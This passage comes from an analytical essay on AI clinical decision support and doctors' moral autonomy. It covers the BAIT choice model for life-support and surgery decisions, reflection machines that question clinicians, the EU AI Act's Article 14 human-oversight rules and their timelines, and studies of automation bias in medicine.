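| Life expectancy before admission: 6–12 months, 1–5 years, over 5 years | 1 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Suffering: limited, severe | 0 | −1.14 | −0.39 |
| Heart impairment: four grades | 1 | −0.85 | −0.22 |
| Lung impairment: none, moderate, severe | 1 | −1.33 | −0.40 |
| Kidney impairment: none, pre-dialysis, dialysis | 0 | −0.38 | −0.22 |
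| Neurological impairment: three grades | 1 | −0.70 | −0.26 |
| Tube feeding: no, yes | 0 | −0.78 | −0.38 |
| Expected disabilities: possibly acceptable to patient or family, most likely unacceptable | 0 | −3.28 | −1.94 |
| Constant | | 7.28 | 3.55 |

For continuing treatment, the sum is 7.28 + 1.25 − (2 × 1.85) − 1.08 + 0.49 − 0.85 − 1.33 − 0.70 = 1.36. The same calculation for a trial gives 1.04 with unrounded weights. Raising e to these powers gives 3.9 and 2.8, and withdrawal has e⁰ = 1. These add up to 7.7, so the probability of continuing is 3.9 ÷ 7.7, or about 50 per cent.

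The next table shows how the percentages change if he is 85, or if he is still 70 but would most likely find his expected disabilities unacceptable.

| Patient | Continue | One-week trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 70, disabilities possibly acceptable | 50% | 37% | 13% |
| Aged 85, disabilities possibly acceptable | 23% | 40% | 37% |
| Aged 70, disabilities most likely unacceptable | 9% | 26% | 64% |

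Raising the age from 70 to 85 multiplies the odds of continuing rather than withdrawing by e^−1.85, or about 0.16, so they fall from 3.9 to 0.6. The probability of continuing falls much less steeply, from 50 to 23 per cent, because it takes all three options into account, while the odds compare only two. A doctor who confused the two measures would badly misjudge how much her colleagues care about age.

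### Straight lines and average doctors

The model gives every step within a criterion the same weight. Moving from age 40 to 55 lowers the utility of continuing by 1.85, and so does moving from 70 to 85. Thoral and colleagues tested this assumption by giving each level its own weight, and found that the effects of age, life expectancy, lung impairment and kidney impairment were not linear. They kept the linear version because it was simpler and easier to interpret.

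That choice can distort the advice, and an explanation that is easier to read is of little use to a clinician if it misdescribes her colleagues' reasons. Suppose doctors hardly distinguish between patients of 40 and 55 but become much stricter after 70. A straight line would understate their support for treating a 55-year-old. In the Groningen pilot, separate weights for each level showed how doctors responded to doubtful parents. The later nationwide model gave every step in parental preference the same weight of 0.65, so it could not have shown such a pattern.

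The Amsterdam model also gives all doctors the same weights and treats their remaining disagreements as random variation. If half of them ignored age and half thought it decisive, the model would estimate a moderate weight that nobody held. The 50 per cent figure for the man of 70 could mean that doctors disagree on principle, or that most of them are unsure. Colleagues would need to discuss these two situations differently, but they can't tell from the screen which one applies. Other choice models allow the weights to vary between people, but they are harder to estimate from a small group.

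McFadden's rho-squared, which measures how much better a choice model fits the data than pure guessing among the three options, was 0.25. It uses the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the doctors' actual choices. The log-likelihood is −989 for guessing and −716 for the model. Subtracting 1 for each of the model's 26 weights and constants lowers the model's figure to −742, which gives 1 − 742/989 = 0.25.

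Van Varsseveld and colleagues note that researchers usually regard values between 0.2 and 0.4 as a good fit. The figure does not mean that the model predicted a quarter of the choices correctly. The log-likelihood implies that the model typically gave the option a doctor chose a probability of about 45 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for a guess. That is a useful improvement, but much of what made one doctor continue and another withdraw remains unexplained.

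### Weights that a doctor can question

BAIT quantifies value judgements that hospitals rarely discuss in numbers. In the Amsterdam model, being 85 instead of 55 lowers the utility of continuing by 3.70, even though frailty, previous life expectancy and expected organ damage are counted separately. That is about as much as the 3.28 for disabilities that the patient would most likely find unacceptable. An intensivist may think age deserves this much weight or find it indefensible, and in either case she can raise it with her colleagues. Oncologists looking at Watson's green labels had no such weight to dispute.

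The weights cannot show her why her colleagues chose as they did, as Thoral and colleagues acknowledge. Thoral and colleagues suggest that doctors may use frailty to decide whom to admit, and age to decide how far to go with treatment afterwards. But the weight on age could also come from a belief that older patients recover badly, or from a view that they have already had their share of life. Evidence could correct the belief about recovery but could not settle whether older patients have had their share. A doctor who adopts the weight without knowing the reasons behind it falls short of Dworkin's requirement that she bear responsibility for her principles.

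The reasons in the model come from doctors who do the same work as the doctor using it, so she has better grounds for taking them seriously than if a software company had chosen them. They are still the group's reasons and may not be hers. Even if she took part in the experiment, her 25 choices are far too few to estimate 26 numbers for her alone, so the system cannot show her how her own judgement differs from the average.

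A percentage leaves more room for judgement than a single recommendation. If the screen shows that 26 per cent of doctors would try another week, a doctor who would do the same learns that many colleagues agree with her. A hospital guideline might record only the majority's choice. Thoral and colleagues use this point to argue that showing percentages without direct advice reduces the pressure to conform.

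### How "would" becomes "should"

ten Broeke and colleagues describe BAIT as a report of what experts would do, and leave it to guidelines to prescribe what a doctor should do. Vierhout, in a 2024 master's dissertation in philosophy, doubts that users will keep the two apart. The experts presumably took the guidelines into account when they chose. If 90 per cent of them would operate, a doctor with the same training may infer that she probably would too, and then that she should.

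The system's own researchers have already made part of this move. In 2021, ten Broeke and colleagues described the output as the probability that an expert would recommend surgery. By 2025, Verhoeven and colleagues called it the percentage of experts who "advise laparotomy for this patient", and they sorted the percentages into advice for surgery and for comfort care. Participants in the Dutch triage simulation did much the same with advice they wrongly attributed to other doctors.

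An intensivist facing an unfamiliar situation can reasonably follow experienced colleagues who largely agree, because their agreement is the kind of reason Scanlon required. But 36 doctors in one city share teachers, habits and a legal system, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 36 independent opinions would be. Thoral and colleagues concede that BAIT may unintentionally reinforce majority opinion. They know of no large studies of peer pressure on end-of-life decisions, but they cite a study of doctors' networks that suggests at least a modest effect.

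Vierhout thinks the pressure will be greatest when a doctor has to justify herself afterwards. After a child's death, "most experts would have done the same" is easy to say and to check, while experience and a sense of the family are hard to put into words. A doctor who expects a lawsuit may therefore give less weight to what she cannot document. Van den Hoven described the same predicament in 2023. It may be especially serious with BAIT, because the professional standard often determines whether treatment counts as futile, and a percentage of peers can easily be mistaken for a measure of that standard.

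Vierhout also argues that BAIT would make moral practice conservative. The weights record what doctors thought at the time of the experiment, but doctors learn partly from colleagues who depart from the usual judgement and see what happens. Vierhout considers this especially serious in rare conditions, where each unexpected decision teaches doctors relatively more. The developers' answer is to update the model with real decisions, which would work if doctors continued to judge independently. But if they had already seen the percentages, a 70 per cent majority could attract undecided doctors and become 80 per cent in the next version, even though nobody had found a better reason for that choice.

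The prediction of conservatism is a philosophical one, without data on users. Vierhout also sees a use for BAIT that would counter conservatism. Clinicians could study the weights to discover prejudices or compare their judgement with that of doctors elsewhere. If they found that skin colour affected their choices, they would presumably want to change. But Vierhout adds that once experts have seen and corrected their weights, the model may increasingly reflect the reasons they are willing to give in public. That could be a moral improvement, but it would make the weights a less accurate record of how doctors decide at the bedside.

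Using BAIT for learning fits moral autonomy better than using it at the moment of decision, because doctors in a staff meeting have time to ask why age weighs so heavily and whether it should, while a doctor alone at night can mostly just compare her opinion with the percentage.

### Missing circumstances and missing patients

Thoral and colleagues list influences on real decisions that the experiment left out, including staffing, pressure on beds, earlier family meetings, religious beliefs and a doctor's experience of litigation. Leaving out litigation is not regrettable, because whether a patient stays on a ventilator should not depend on whether his doctor was once sued. The experiment also left out the diagnosis, which is more serious because two patients with the same scores may have diseases that progress very differently. It also captured a single moment, whereas intensivists reassess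 their patients repeatedly and learn from how they respond.

In one Groningen case, the nationwide model estimated that 93.7 per cent of experts would operate on a baby whose parents wanted surgery. The doctors decided against it because the baby weighed less than 500 grams and had severe sepsis that persisted despite antibiotics, along with a low platelet count that transfusions did not correct. The model had no separate fields for these complications. Moral supervision would have required a doctor using it to notice for herself that the most important facts were not on the screen.

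Patients took no part in setting the Amsterdam weights. The form includes their values, but the doctors' choices determined how much those values count. The formula also adds the criteria together, so no single criterion can override the rest. For example, a woman of 40 might face a mild to moderate neurological disability that she would most likely find unacceptable. If she has the most favourable level on every other criterion, the weights imply that about 96 per cent of doctors would continue treatment without a time limit. Perhaps they would, hoping that she might adapt. But the model produces this figure because her youth and healthy organs outweigh her values, much as a large medical benefit could outweigh a competent refusal in METHAD. Ten Broeke and colleagues mention choice models for people who refuse certain trade-offs, which might better represent respect for a patient's values.

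Thoral and colleagues report that, in similar choice experiments, members of the public were more likely than doctors and nurses to choose withdrawal. They therefore recommend comparing their model with the views of the general population and patient associations. If the difference also holds in Amsterdam, a doctor who follows the majority of her peers may keep some patients on life support longer than they would have wanted. Respecting those patients' autonomy would mean following their judgement instead of her profession's.

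### Agreement with real decisions

Verhoeven and colleagues compared BAIT with real decisions about 40 babies in Groningen, 20 who had surgery and 20 who received comfort care. Doctors entered each baby's details from old records, and the researchers looked for the percentage that best separated the two groups. A model based only on Groningen's experts matched the actual decision in 85 per cent of cases, and the nationwide model matched it in 80 per cent.

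These figures make the system look somewhat better than it is. The researchers chose the dividing lines using the same 40 babies, and the doctors who filled in the details may have known how each case ended. The dividing line for the nationwide model was 89 per cent, so when the model estimated 88.8 per cent support for surgery for one baby who received comfort care, the study counted this as agreement.

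A doctor would be unlikely to read 88.8 per cent as advice against operating. For the babies who received comfort care, the nationwide model's median estimate was that 67.5 per cent of experts would have operated, and for about three quarters of these babies the figure was above 56 per cent. If their doctors had treated the percentage as a majority vote, most of the babies would have had surgery. Nobody knows whether surgery would have been better for them, because there is no agreed standard for the right decision. But doctors who conform to the majority could change what happens to patients, even when a model's measured agreement with practice is high.

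The gap may have arisen partly because the parents' wishes appeared to influence real decisions more than the model allowed for. Vierhout suggests it may also have arisen because experts judging hypothetical cases express what they believe they should do, which may differ from what they do when they face a real child and her parents.

Councyl has a commercial interest in these results. Heyning owns the company, Chorus co-founded it, and ten Broeke and Mulia work for it. All four hospital papers have at least one Councyl author, and the two employees helped analyse the Amsterdam data. Thoral and colleagues disclose these interests and have published their data and code, so others can check the calculations, but an independent team would be better placed to judge whether the system helps anyone.

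None of the four papers measures whether seeing BAIT's percentages changes what doctors decide for real patients. Verhoeven and colleagues tested agreement with past decisions, and the Amsterdam experiment used only invented patients. In a fair test, doctors would record their own decision and reasons before seeing the percentage, and then record whether they changed their minds. If they moved towards the majority without giving any new reason, that would be good evidence for the worry about conformity. If they noticed something they had overlooked, or kept a minority view and defended it better, BAIT would have strengthened their judgement.

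## Systems that question the clinician instead of advising

Clinicians see Watson's colours, METHAD's score and BAIT's percentages before they have reached their own decision. Some researchers think software would help clinicians' judgement more if it let them decide first and then asked them about the decision. Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues describe such a system in *Reflection Machines* (2023). They write that ordinary decision support thinks "for" the doctor, while a reflection machine thinks "against" her. Van Eerdt's bachelor's thesis from the same Dutch university, *Falsification machines in medical decision making* (2021), used a harsher name for the idea.

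A reflection machine works alongside an ordinary decision support system. The doctor sees the recommendation, makes her choice and then receives a question about it. She can then keep her decision or change it. The recommendation may already have shaped her choice by the time she receives the question.

### A missed diagnosis

Haselager and colleagues illustrate the idea with a 40-year-old man who has had low back pain for over a year. He takes morphine, can't work, needs help getting dressed and feels depressed. After he walks 500 metres, the pain spreads to both legs, and it fades when he rests. He tends to lean forward and finds walking downhill harder than uphill.

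His orthopaedic surgeon uses a Nijmegen tool that compares patients' questionnaires with the results of earlier patients a year after treatment. It estimates his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28 per cent, so she sends him to a programme of physical and psychological pain management. He becomes more positive but is still in pain. Then a physiotherapist wonders whether he has spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the canal around the nerves. A scan confirms it, and three months after an operation his symptoms have gone.

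Haselager and colleagues propose that the machine ask about the weakest evidence for the doctor's decision, the strongest evidence for the alternative, and missing evidence that could change the answer. If the surgeon had just entered her choice of the pain programme, the machine might ask what she made of leg pain that starts after 500 metres and stops with rest, which is strong evidence for the alternative. It might also ask whether a scan would change her mind. Neither question tells her the diagnosis, so she has to work out what the symptom means. If she still prefers the programme, she will have a better reason for it.

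The example benefits from hindsight. The cause of chronic low back pain is unknown in 85 to 90 per cent of patients, so similar questions would often fail to reveal one, and some would lead to needless scans. The machine was also hypothetical when Haselager and colleagues described it. They planned to measure whether it reduced overreliance, how it affected accuracy and decision time, and how doctors felt about using it.

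### How a program can choose its question

A simple prototype from 2022 did produce questions, for two medical and two legal cases. It used a table that recorded how strongly each symptom goes with each diagnosis. One part of the program compared the doctor's diagnosis with the patient's symptoms and calculated its confidence in her answer:

confidence = 1 − (sum of the differences ÷ 2n)

Here n is the number of symptoms with a known link to the diagnosis. Values run from −1 (clearly absent) to 1 (strongly present), so each difference can be as large as 2, and dividing by 2n keeps the result between 0 and 1.

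Suppose a family doctor decides that a child's stomach ache comes from winter flu. The table, filled here with invented values, links flu to fever at 0.9, tiredness at 0.6 and stomach ache at 0.3. The child has no fever (−0.7), is tired (0.6) and has a stomach ache (0.5). These values differ from the table's by 1.6, 0 and 0.2, which add up to 1.8. Dividing that total by 6 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence of 70 per cent. Nearly all the doubt comes from the missing fever, so the program should ask about that.

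Another part of the prototype compared the doctor's answer with the decision support system's advice and asked about any difference, so it questioned only doctors who had departed from the advice. This is a poor safeguard against automation bias, because a doctor who accepted every recommendation would never be questioned, while a more independent colleague would have to defend each departure. In effect, the questions were advice to follow the system. Comparing the decision with the patient's symptoms avoids this problem, because it can prompt a question even when the doctor and the program have both overlooked that the patient has no fever.

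The prototype's developers checked only the program's output, in 50 runs with partly random values in the table. The runs showed that a program can generate such questions from very little data, but not whether the questions help anyone.

### From medical questions to moral ones

The question about leg pain concerns a medical fact. Reflection machines protect moral judgement only if some of their questions are moral ones.

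Haselager and colleagues mention research on deciding for others that could supply questions for such systems. It distinguishes four perspectives: what I want, what I would do in the other person's place, what I should do, and what the other person would do. A surgeon who has chosen to operate on the elderly woman with a broken hip may have asked herself only what she would do in the patient's place, and she may dread immobility more than the patient does. If the system asked her what the patient would choose, and how she knows, she might talk to the patient again. BAIT's percentages cover none of these perspectives because they show what other doctors would do.

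Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, have since sorted possible questions into types. They started from Socratic questioning, which tests a belief by asking for its reasons and assumptions, and from an existing bank of questions about explaining AI. They briefly discussed the taxonomy with two medical and three educational researchers, which is enough to check whether the questions seem relevant but hardly enough to tell whether they would make a tired doctor think harder.

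Whoever writes the questions also influences the decision. A system that always asked how much longer the patient might live with surgery, and never what she fears about being in hospital, would push doctors towards operating even if it never recommended surgery. Haselager and colleagues acknowledge that the system's designers become new participants in the decision, and that this could create new gaps in responsibility.

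Involving clinicians in the design might help, but they would have to consider more than convenience. In *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rambach, Gleim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies in which clinical staff helped develop or test such tools. Staff mostly helped to specify requirements, fit the software to their work and design its explanations. The studies addressed autonomy and responsibility only implicitly and rarely discussed fairness or bias. Physicians took part in nearly all the studies, nurses often and other professions only occasionally.

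### Support that raises the values openly

In *Respecting Human Autonomy in Critical Care Clinical Decision Support*, Hendriks, Willemsen and colleagues (2021) want software to take part in the moral discussion. They reject the usual view that a system respects doctors' autonomy by staying out of ethical questions and leaving the decision to them. They argue that everyone's thinking depends on their surroundings, and that decision support would be pointless if it influenced nobody.

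Supposedly neutral support can still steer clinicians. McNeil and colleagues (1982) found that most physicians preferred surgery to radiation when they read that 90 per cent of patients survive the operation, but only half did when they read that 10 per cent die. Optional recommendations can also make treatment less safe, because some doctors resist what feels like an attempt to control them.

Hendriks and colleagues therefore define autonomy as the ability to decide, plan and act in ways one believes will help achieve one's goals. This definition allows for influence, but it is looser than moral autonomy, because a doctor can pursue a goal effectively without asking whether it is right for the patient.

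Their proposed system would learn a care team's goals and values by following its conversations, many of which already have a fixed structure. Suppose a woman is in her third week on a ventilator. On the morning round, the staff discuss her oxygen, her kidneys and an infection, all with the aim of stabilising her. The system could point out that nobody has mentioned what she told her daughter about long treatment. It could then explain that another week gives her some chance of leaving intensive care but also means suffering she may not have wanted. If the nurse thinks the team should stop and the intensivist doesn't, the system could point out that disagreement too.

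Hendriks and colleagues suggest presenting the case as a story that connects the patient's life before admission with her condition now and her likely future. A template would separate observations, interpretations, value judgements and actions. In this case, "she grimaces during suctioning" is an observation, "she is in pain" an interpretation, and "this is more than she should have to bear" a value judgement. A doctor who sees them separately can accept the first two and dispute the third, which a single score from METHAD would not allow.

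The other half of the proposal fits moral autonomy less well. Hendriks and colleagues also want the software to frame information and set defaults so that quick, intuitive decisions match the team's and the patient's values. In their example, a resuscitation program would not start automatically for a patient who has refused resuscitation, though staff could still start it. This default is easy to accept because the patient has stated her wish. But if the system has to infer a value from overheard conversation and then arranges the screen to favour it, the doctor may never notice, and McDougall's complaint about hidden values applies again.

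Time pressure makes this harder to avoid. Hendriks and colleagues cite a median of 1,348 data points per intensive care patient per day, and research showing that experts under pressure tend to adopt the first workable plan they think of. The researchers therefore propose showing a doctor only the alternatives she would probably prefer to her own plan. This saves her time, but it depends on the system's prediction of her preferences, and it would leave out the options most likely to make her reconsider those preferences.

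The proposal is conceptual, and Hendriks and colleagues leave open how anyone would measure its success. Three of the four worked for Philips Research.

### Comparing a unit's principles with its decisions

Some moral questions arise only across many patients, so no prompt about a single case will reveal them. Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023) propose in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* that people and software examine such questions together.

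Jonker and colleagues borrow a method from the philosopher John Rawls called wide reflective equilibrium. Someone using it compares her moral principles, her judgements about particular cases and her background theories about how the world works. Where they conflict, she may revise any of them, going back and forth until they fit. Jonker and colleagues combine this with a control loop from computing, in which a system monitors and analyses its own behaviour, plans a change and carries it out. Engineers designed the loop to relieve people of supervision, but Jonker and colleagues put people back into it where a decision has moral implications.

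Their own example is an imagined negotiation. A woman wants a fair deal with a man who is worse off than she is, and chooses to define fairness by need. Her software detects that he has rejected an offer that clearly favoured him, but she has to work out why. She realises that she has hurt his pride, and adds a job he can do for her in return, so that the deal meets his need and also treats them as equals.

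To use this method, the staff of an intensive care unit might first adopt the principle that age alone should not decide who stays on life support. Software could then compare the principle with their past decisions and find that they withdraw treatment far more often from 85-year-olds than from 55-year-olds with the same frailty and organ damage, as would be expected from the Amsterdam weights for age. The staff must then explain the difference. If they believe that older patients recover badly, they can check this background theory against evidence. If the theory fails, they must change either their decisions or their principle, and record why.

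Software suits this task because no doctor can see such a pattern from the bedside, and the staff can discuss it without delaying anyone's treatment. But the software can miss a great deal, because it can monitor a value only through a measurable sign. For example, it would not flag a broken promise to a patient if nobody had created a field for promises. Jonker and colleagues also warn that a mathematical measure of fairness is not enough without people who think about fairness themselves.

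### Skill and values within one field

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, name two things a person needs to govern her own actions within a field such as surgery. Skilled competence is the ability to make informed judgements in the field, and authentic value-formation is the ability to form values about it that are really her own. A decision support system can damage the first if it gives no reliable sign of when it fails, and the second if it gradually changes what its users care about. Buijsman and colleagues recommend specifying the system's role carefully, providing "defeaters" (signals that give the user a reason to doubt the output) and supporting reflective practice.

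The three measures might work together in the Nijmegen back pain tool. The tool predicts how patients will do after each treatment, so its screen could display a notice to the surgeon that it does not look for a cause of the pain. A defeater could warn her that leg pain after 500 metres calls for a diagnosis before any prediction. According to Haselager and colleagues, the clinic plans to have physician assistants, who know less about when to operate, see the patients whom the tool steers away from surgery. The assistants would need such a warning even more than the surgeon does.

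Reflective practice would deal with values. The tool counts a treatment as successful if the patient finds his symptoms acceptable a year later. A surgeon who sees that measure every day may come to treat it as the purpose of her work, even for a patient who would put up with a lot of pain if he could lift his grandchildren. If she reviewed a few old cases each month, with the patients' own aims beside the tool's predictions, she would have a chance to notice the change. A warning on the screen could not help her notice it, because the prediction may be accurate in such a case.

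### What happens when people decide first

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these ideas on 628 people recruited online. Participants read about invented characters and chose the best exercise for each from seven options. They did five cases alone, then 14 with or without help, then five more alone to show what they had learned. The simulated AI was right about 71 per cent of the time.

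One group saw the AI's choice with reasons for it. Another saw an explanation comparing the AI's choice with the one an average person would probably make, for instance why running is better than pilates for someone who wants to lose weight. A third group had to answer first and then saw the AI's choice compared with their own.

| What participants saw | Correct with help | Followed wrong advice | Correct alone afterwards | Felt autonomy |
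|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | about 31% | – | 32% | Higher |
| Advice with reasons | 58% | 58% | 39% | Lower |
| Advice compared with a likely human choice | 56% | 58% | 47% | Higher |
| Own answer first, then advice compared with it | 57% | 59% | 43% | Lower |

People who saw the comparison with a likely human choice learned significantly more than people who saw only reasons, and the two groups were about equally accurate while they had help. People who answered first did not learn significantly more than the reasons-only group. A fifth group, for whom the program picked the comparison at random, scored 41 per cent afterwards.

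The results were more worrying when the AI gave wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who committed to their own answer first were less likely to follow an AI's mistakes, but in this study, committing first did not reduce that likelihood. The researchers suspect that the explanations of why a participant's own answer was worse were too persuasive. When the AI was wrong, participants across all the groups with help were right 14 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people who had no help on the same cases. A reflection machine carries the same risk, since a well-aimed question can also lead a doctor to abandon a correct decision.

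Deciding first also made people feel less competent and less autonomous, although they had formed a view of their own. Perhaps they felt the program was marking their work. As with the drone operators, how people felt is a poor guide to how much judgement they exercised. But doctors may refuse to use a system that makes them feel like pupils. Participants did not find any of the designs significantly more demanding than the others, but Buçinca and colleagues note that similar measures have slowed people down in other studies.

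These results do not show what clinicians would do, because the participants were laypeople choosing exercises and the experiment covered only short-term learning. The "correct" answers came from a model of one expert's choices, which weighed each character's goals, fitness and preferences, so learning meant coming closer to that expert's weighting. That is a suitable goal when teaching a factual skill, but a doctor who came to weigh length of life against comfort exactly as her software does would not have gained moral autonomy.

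The evidence from medicine is thinner. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) found that giving physicians the evidence for and against a decision did not make them more accurate, although the physicians liked being made to reflect. Jacobs and colleagues (cited by Buçinca and colleagues) found that clinicians would like a system to explain why its advice differs from established standards of care. That might suit doctors better than a comparison with their own answer, because it criticises a guideline rather than their competence.

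### When the software should simply tell her

Participants in the exercise experiment were right almost twice as often with advice as without it. A system that only asked questions would lose much of that gain, and in a hospital, patients would bear the loss. A program that detects a dangerous dose should warn the doctor immediately. Asking her instead whether she has considered the patient's kidneys might improve her reasoning, but it would put the patient at risk.

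Reflection machines question the clinician after the ordinary system has given its advice, so they don't withhold any. Designs that make the doctor commit to a decision first only delay the advice, which is harmless if she has an hour but may be harmful if she has only a minute. Questions make most sense where the software has no answer to withhold, such as when it asks a surgeon what a patient with a broken hip wants.

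How often the system asks questions also matters. The 2022 prototype responded to every decision, and a doctor who answers the same question forty times a day will soon click it away, as the Therac-25 operator ignored her error messages. In the Dutch triage simulation, participants hardly looked at explanations because other patients were waiting. A hospital could limit the questions to irreversible decisions, or to recommendations that a doctor accepts within seconds. Withdrawing life support is a good candidate, because writing down why this patient would want it takes a doctor much less time than she will later spend explaining it to the family.

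## The right to overrule the machine, and whether clinicians use it

A good question helps a doctor only if she can then act against the software's advice. The European Union's AI Act requires this freedom for "high-risk" systems, which include most medical AI. Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, lists the abilities a person needs to overrule a machine. Researchers have tested some of these abilities in experiments, and nurses have described what can happen to those abilities on an ordinary shift.

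### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 concerns the people whom a hospital assigns to oversee a system. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the supplier must deliver the system in a form that enables these people to:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
2. remain aware of automation bias
3. interpret the output correctly
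4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene in its operation, or stop it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

An intensivist with all five abilities would know how often her mortality program had wrongly predicted death. She would remember that people tend to believe such programs, and she would read the percentage correctly. She would also be free to continue treatment despite the prediction, or to switch the program off. Together these abilities cover Funer and Wiesing's conditions of information, competence and freedom to deviate.

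The list doesn't include moral supervision. An oncologist could have all five abilities without noticing that a treatment ranking depends on a preference for longer life. Article 14 doesn't mention built-in values, but it does aim to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a lawyer might argue that such a ranking threatens the patient's fundamental rights.

The wording is also fairly weak. The supplier must enable oversight only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 almost never requires the overseer to do anything. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although police and border authorities can be exempted. Lawmakers did not require a similar check for software that advises ending life support.

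Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires hospitals to appoint overseers with competence, training and authority, as *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* notes. But the hospital chooses the overseers, so it could appoint the consultant and leave the nurse at the bedside with no power to object.

### When the rules reach hospitals

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, on ai-act-law.eu, gives two new dates, and which one applies to a system depends on how it qualifies as high-risk.

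| Kind of system | Part of the Act | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, including most medical devices | Article 6(1) and Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| AI for uses that the Act lists by name, including emergency patient triage | Article 6(2) and Annex III | 2 December 2027 |

For AI in medical devices, the date is therefore 2 August 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that most such software, including clinical decision support, needs an assessment by an independent body under European device law and so automatically counts as high-risk. It thinks a few low-risk devices that manufacturers may certify themselves could fall outside the category. Osborne Clarke, in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), is more doubtful that self-certification keeps a device out of the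 category.

Triage software can fall under both headings. Under the European Commission's non-binding draft guidelines of June 2026, a program that ranks patients in an emergency department is high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment. If it is also a medical device, both sets of rules apply in parallel, according to Osborne Clarke. On a literal reading, its supplier would have to comply from the earlier date. Under the draft, adding a clinician's review does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category.

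Older systems may be exempt for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market, which under Article 111 lasts until their design changes significantly. In 2029, a hospital could therefore still be using software that its developer never had to design for human oversight.

The rules for medical devices may change again before they apply. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee voted by 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to remove requirements that the AI Act and device law duplicate. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants the Commission to write tailored rules for medical AI, while making sure that hospitals have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. The full Parliament still had to vote, and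 then negotiate with the member states. *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) reports that the TÜV association, which represents German companies paid to do such testing, warned against taking medical devices out of the Act.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the only item on the list that concerns a weakness in the overseer. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) was an early large test of it in hospital diagnosis. In the study, 457 American hospital clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI help, they were right 73.0 per cent of the time.

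Ordinary AI predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions from deliberately biased models, including one that favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older, lowered it by 11.3 points. Some participants also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model, which could have revealed that it was relying on the wrong areas. With these maps, biased predictions still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, and the difference of about 2 points could easily have been due to chance.

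The result is a problem for the third ability on the list, because Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as a way to help people read the output correctly. These clinicians had such a tool, a heat map, and the right to ignore the prediction, but many followed it anyway. However, the models predate the widespread use of chatbots in medicine, and a better explanation might work where a heat map failed.

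*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group received only correct recommendations. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

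Physicians given correct advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given partly wrong advice scored 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Because no group worked without AI, some of that gap may come from losing good advice on three cases rather than from being misled by bad advice. Even so, these doctors had taken a 20-hour course, which is more training than most hospitals would offer, and they still did not make up the difference themselves.

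*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first on their own and then after seeing the AI's estimate. They became more accurate overall, but in 7 per cent of cases wrong advice led them to abandon an estimate that had been right. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the mistakes larger. With 28 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect on frequency.

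None of these experiments put a patient at risk. Doctors may be more careful when someone could die, but they may also be more tired. The studies do show that being formally free to disagree with an AI, and knowing that it makes mistakes, is not enough for doctors to catch those mistakes reliably.

Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak defence because people are poor judges of their own bias. *Automation complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 crossover trial in which AI made clinicians more accurate and faster. Nearly half of the errors they still made with AI were associated with its misleading effect, at every level of expertise. In interviews, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them.

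*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on suppliers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A supplier can warn about overreliance in the manual but can't give doctors more time with each patient. The analysis also questions how anyone could enforce a duty to enable awareness of the bias. An inspector can check that the warning exists, but it is harder to check that a registrar remembers it on a night shift.

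Some changes to the output may be more effective than a warning. Janhonen and colleagues report a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) in which a wrong automated diagnosis significantly reduced readers' accuracy. The researchers suggested showing several possible diagnoses instead of one, so that the right answer is more likely to be among them and the reader still has to choose. Designs that ask the doctor a question after she has decided have a similar purpose.

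### Losing the skill to disagree

A clinician can overrule a machine sensibly only if she can still do the work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors lost skill after four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy. The study compared the colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and in the three months after.

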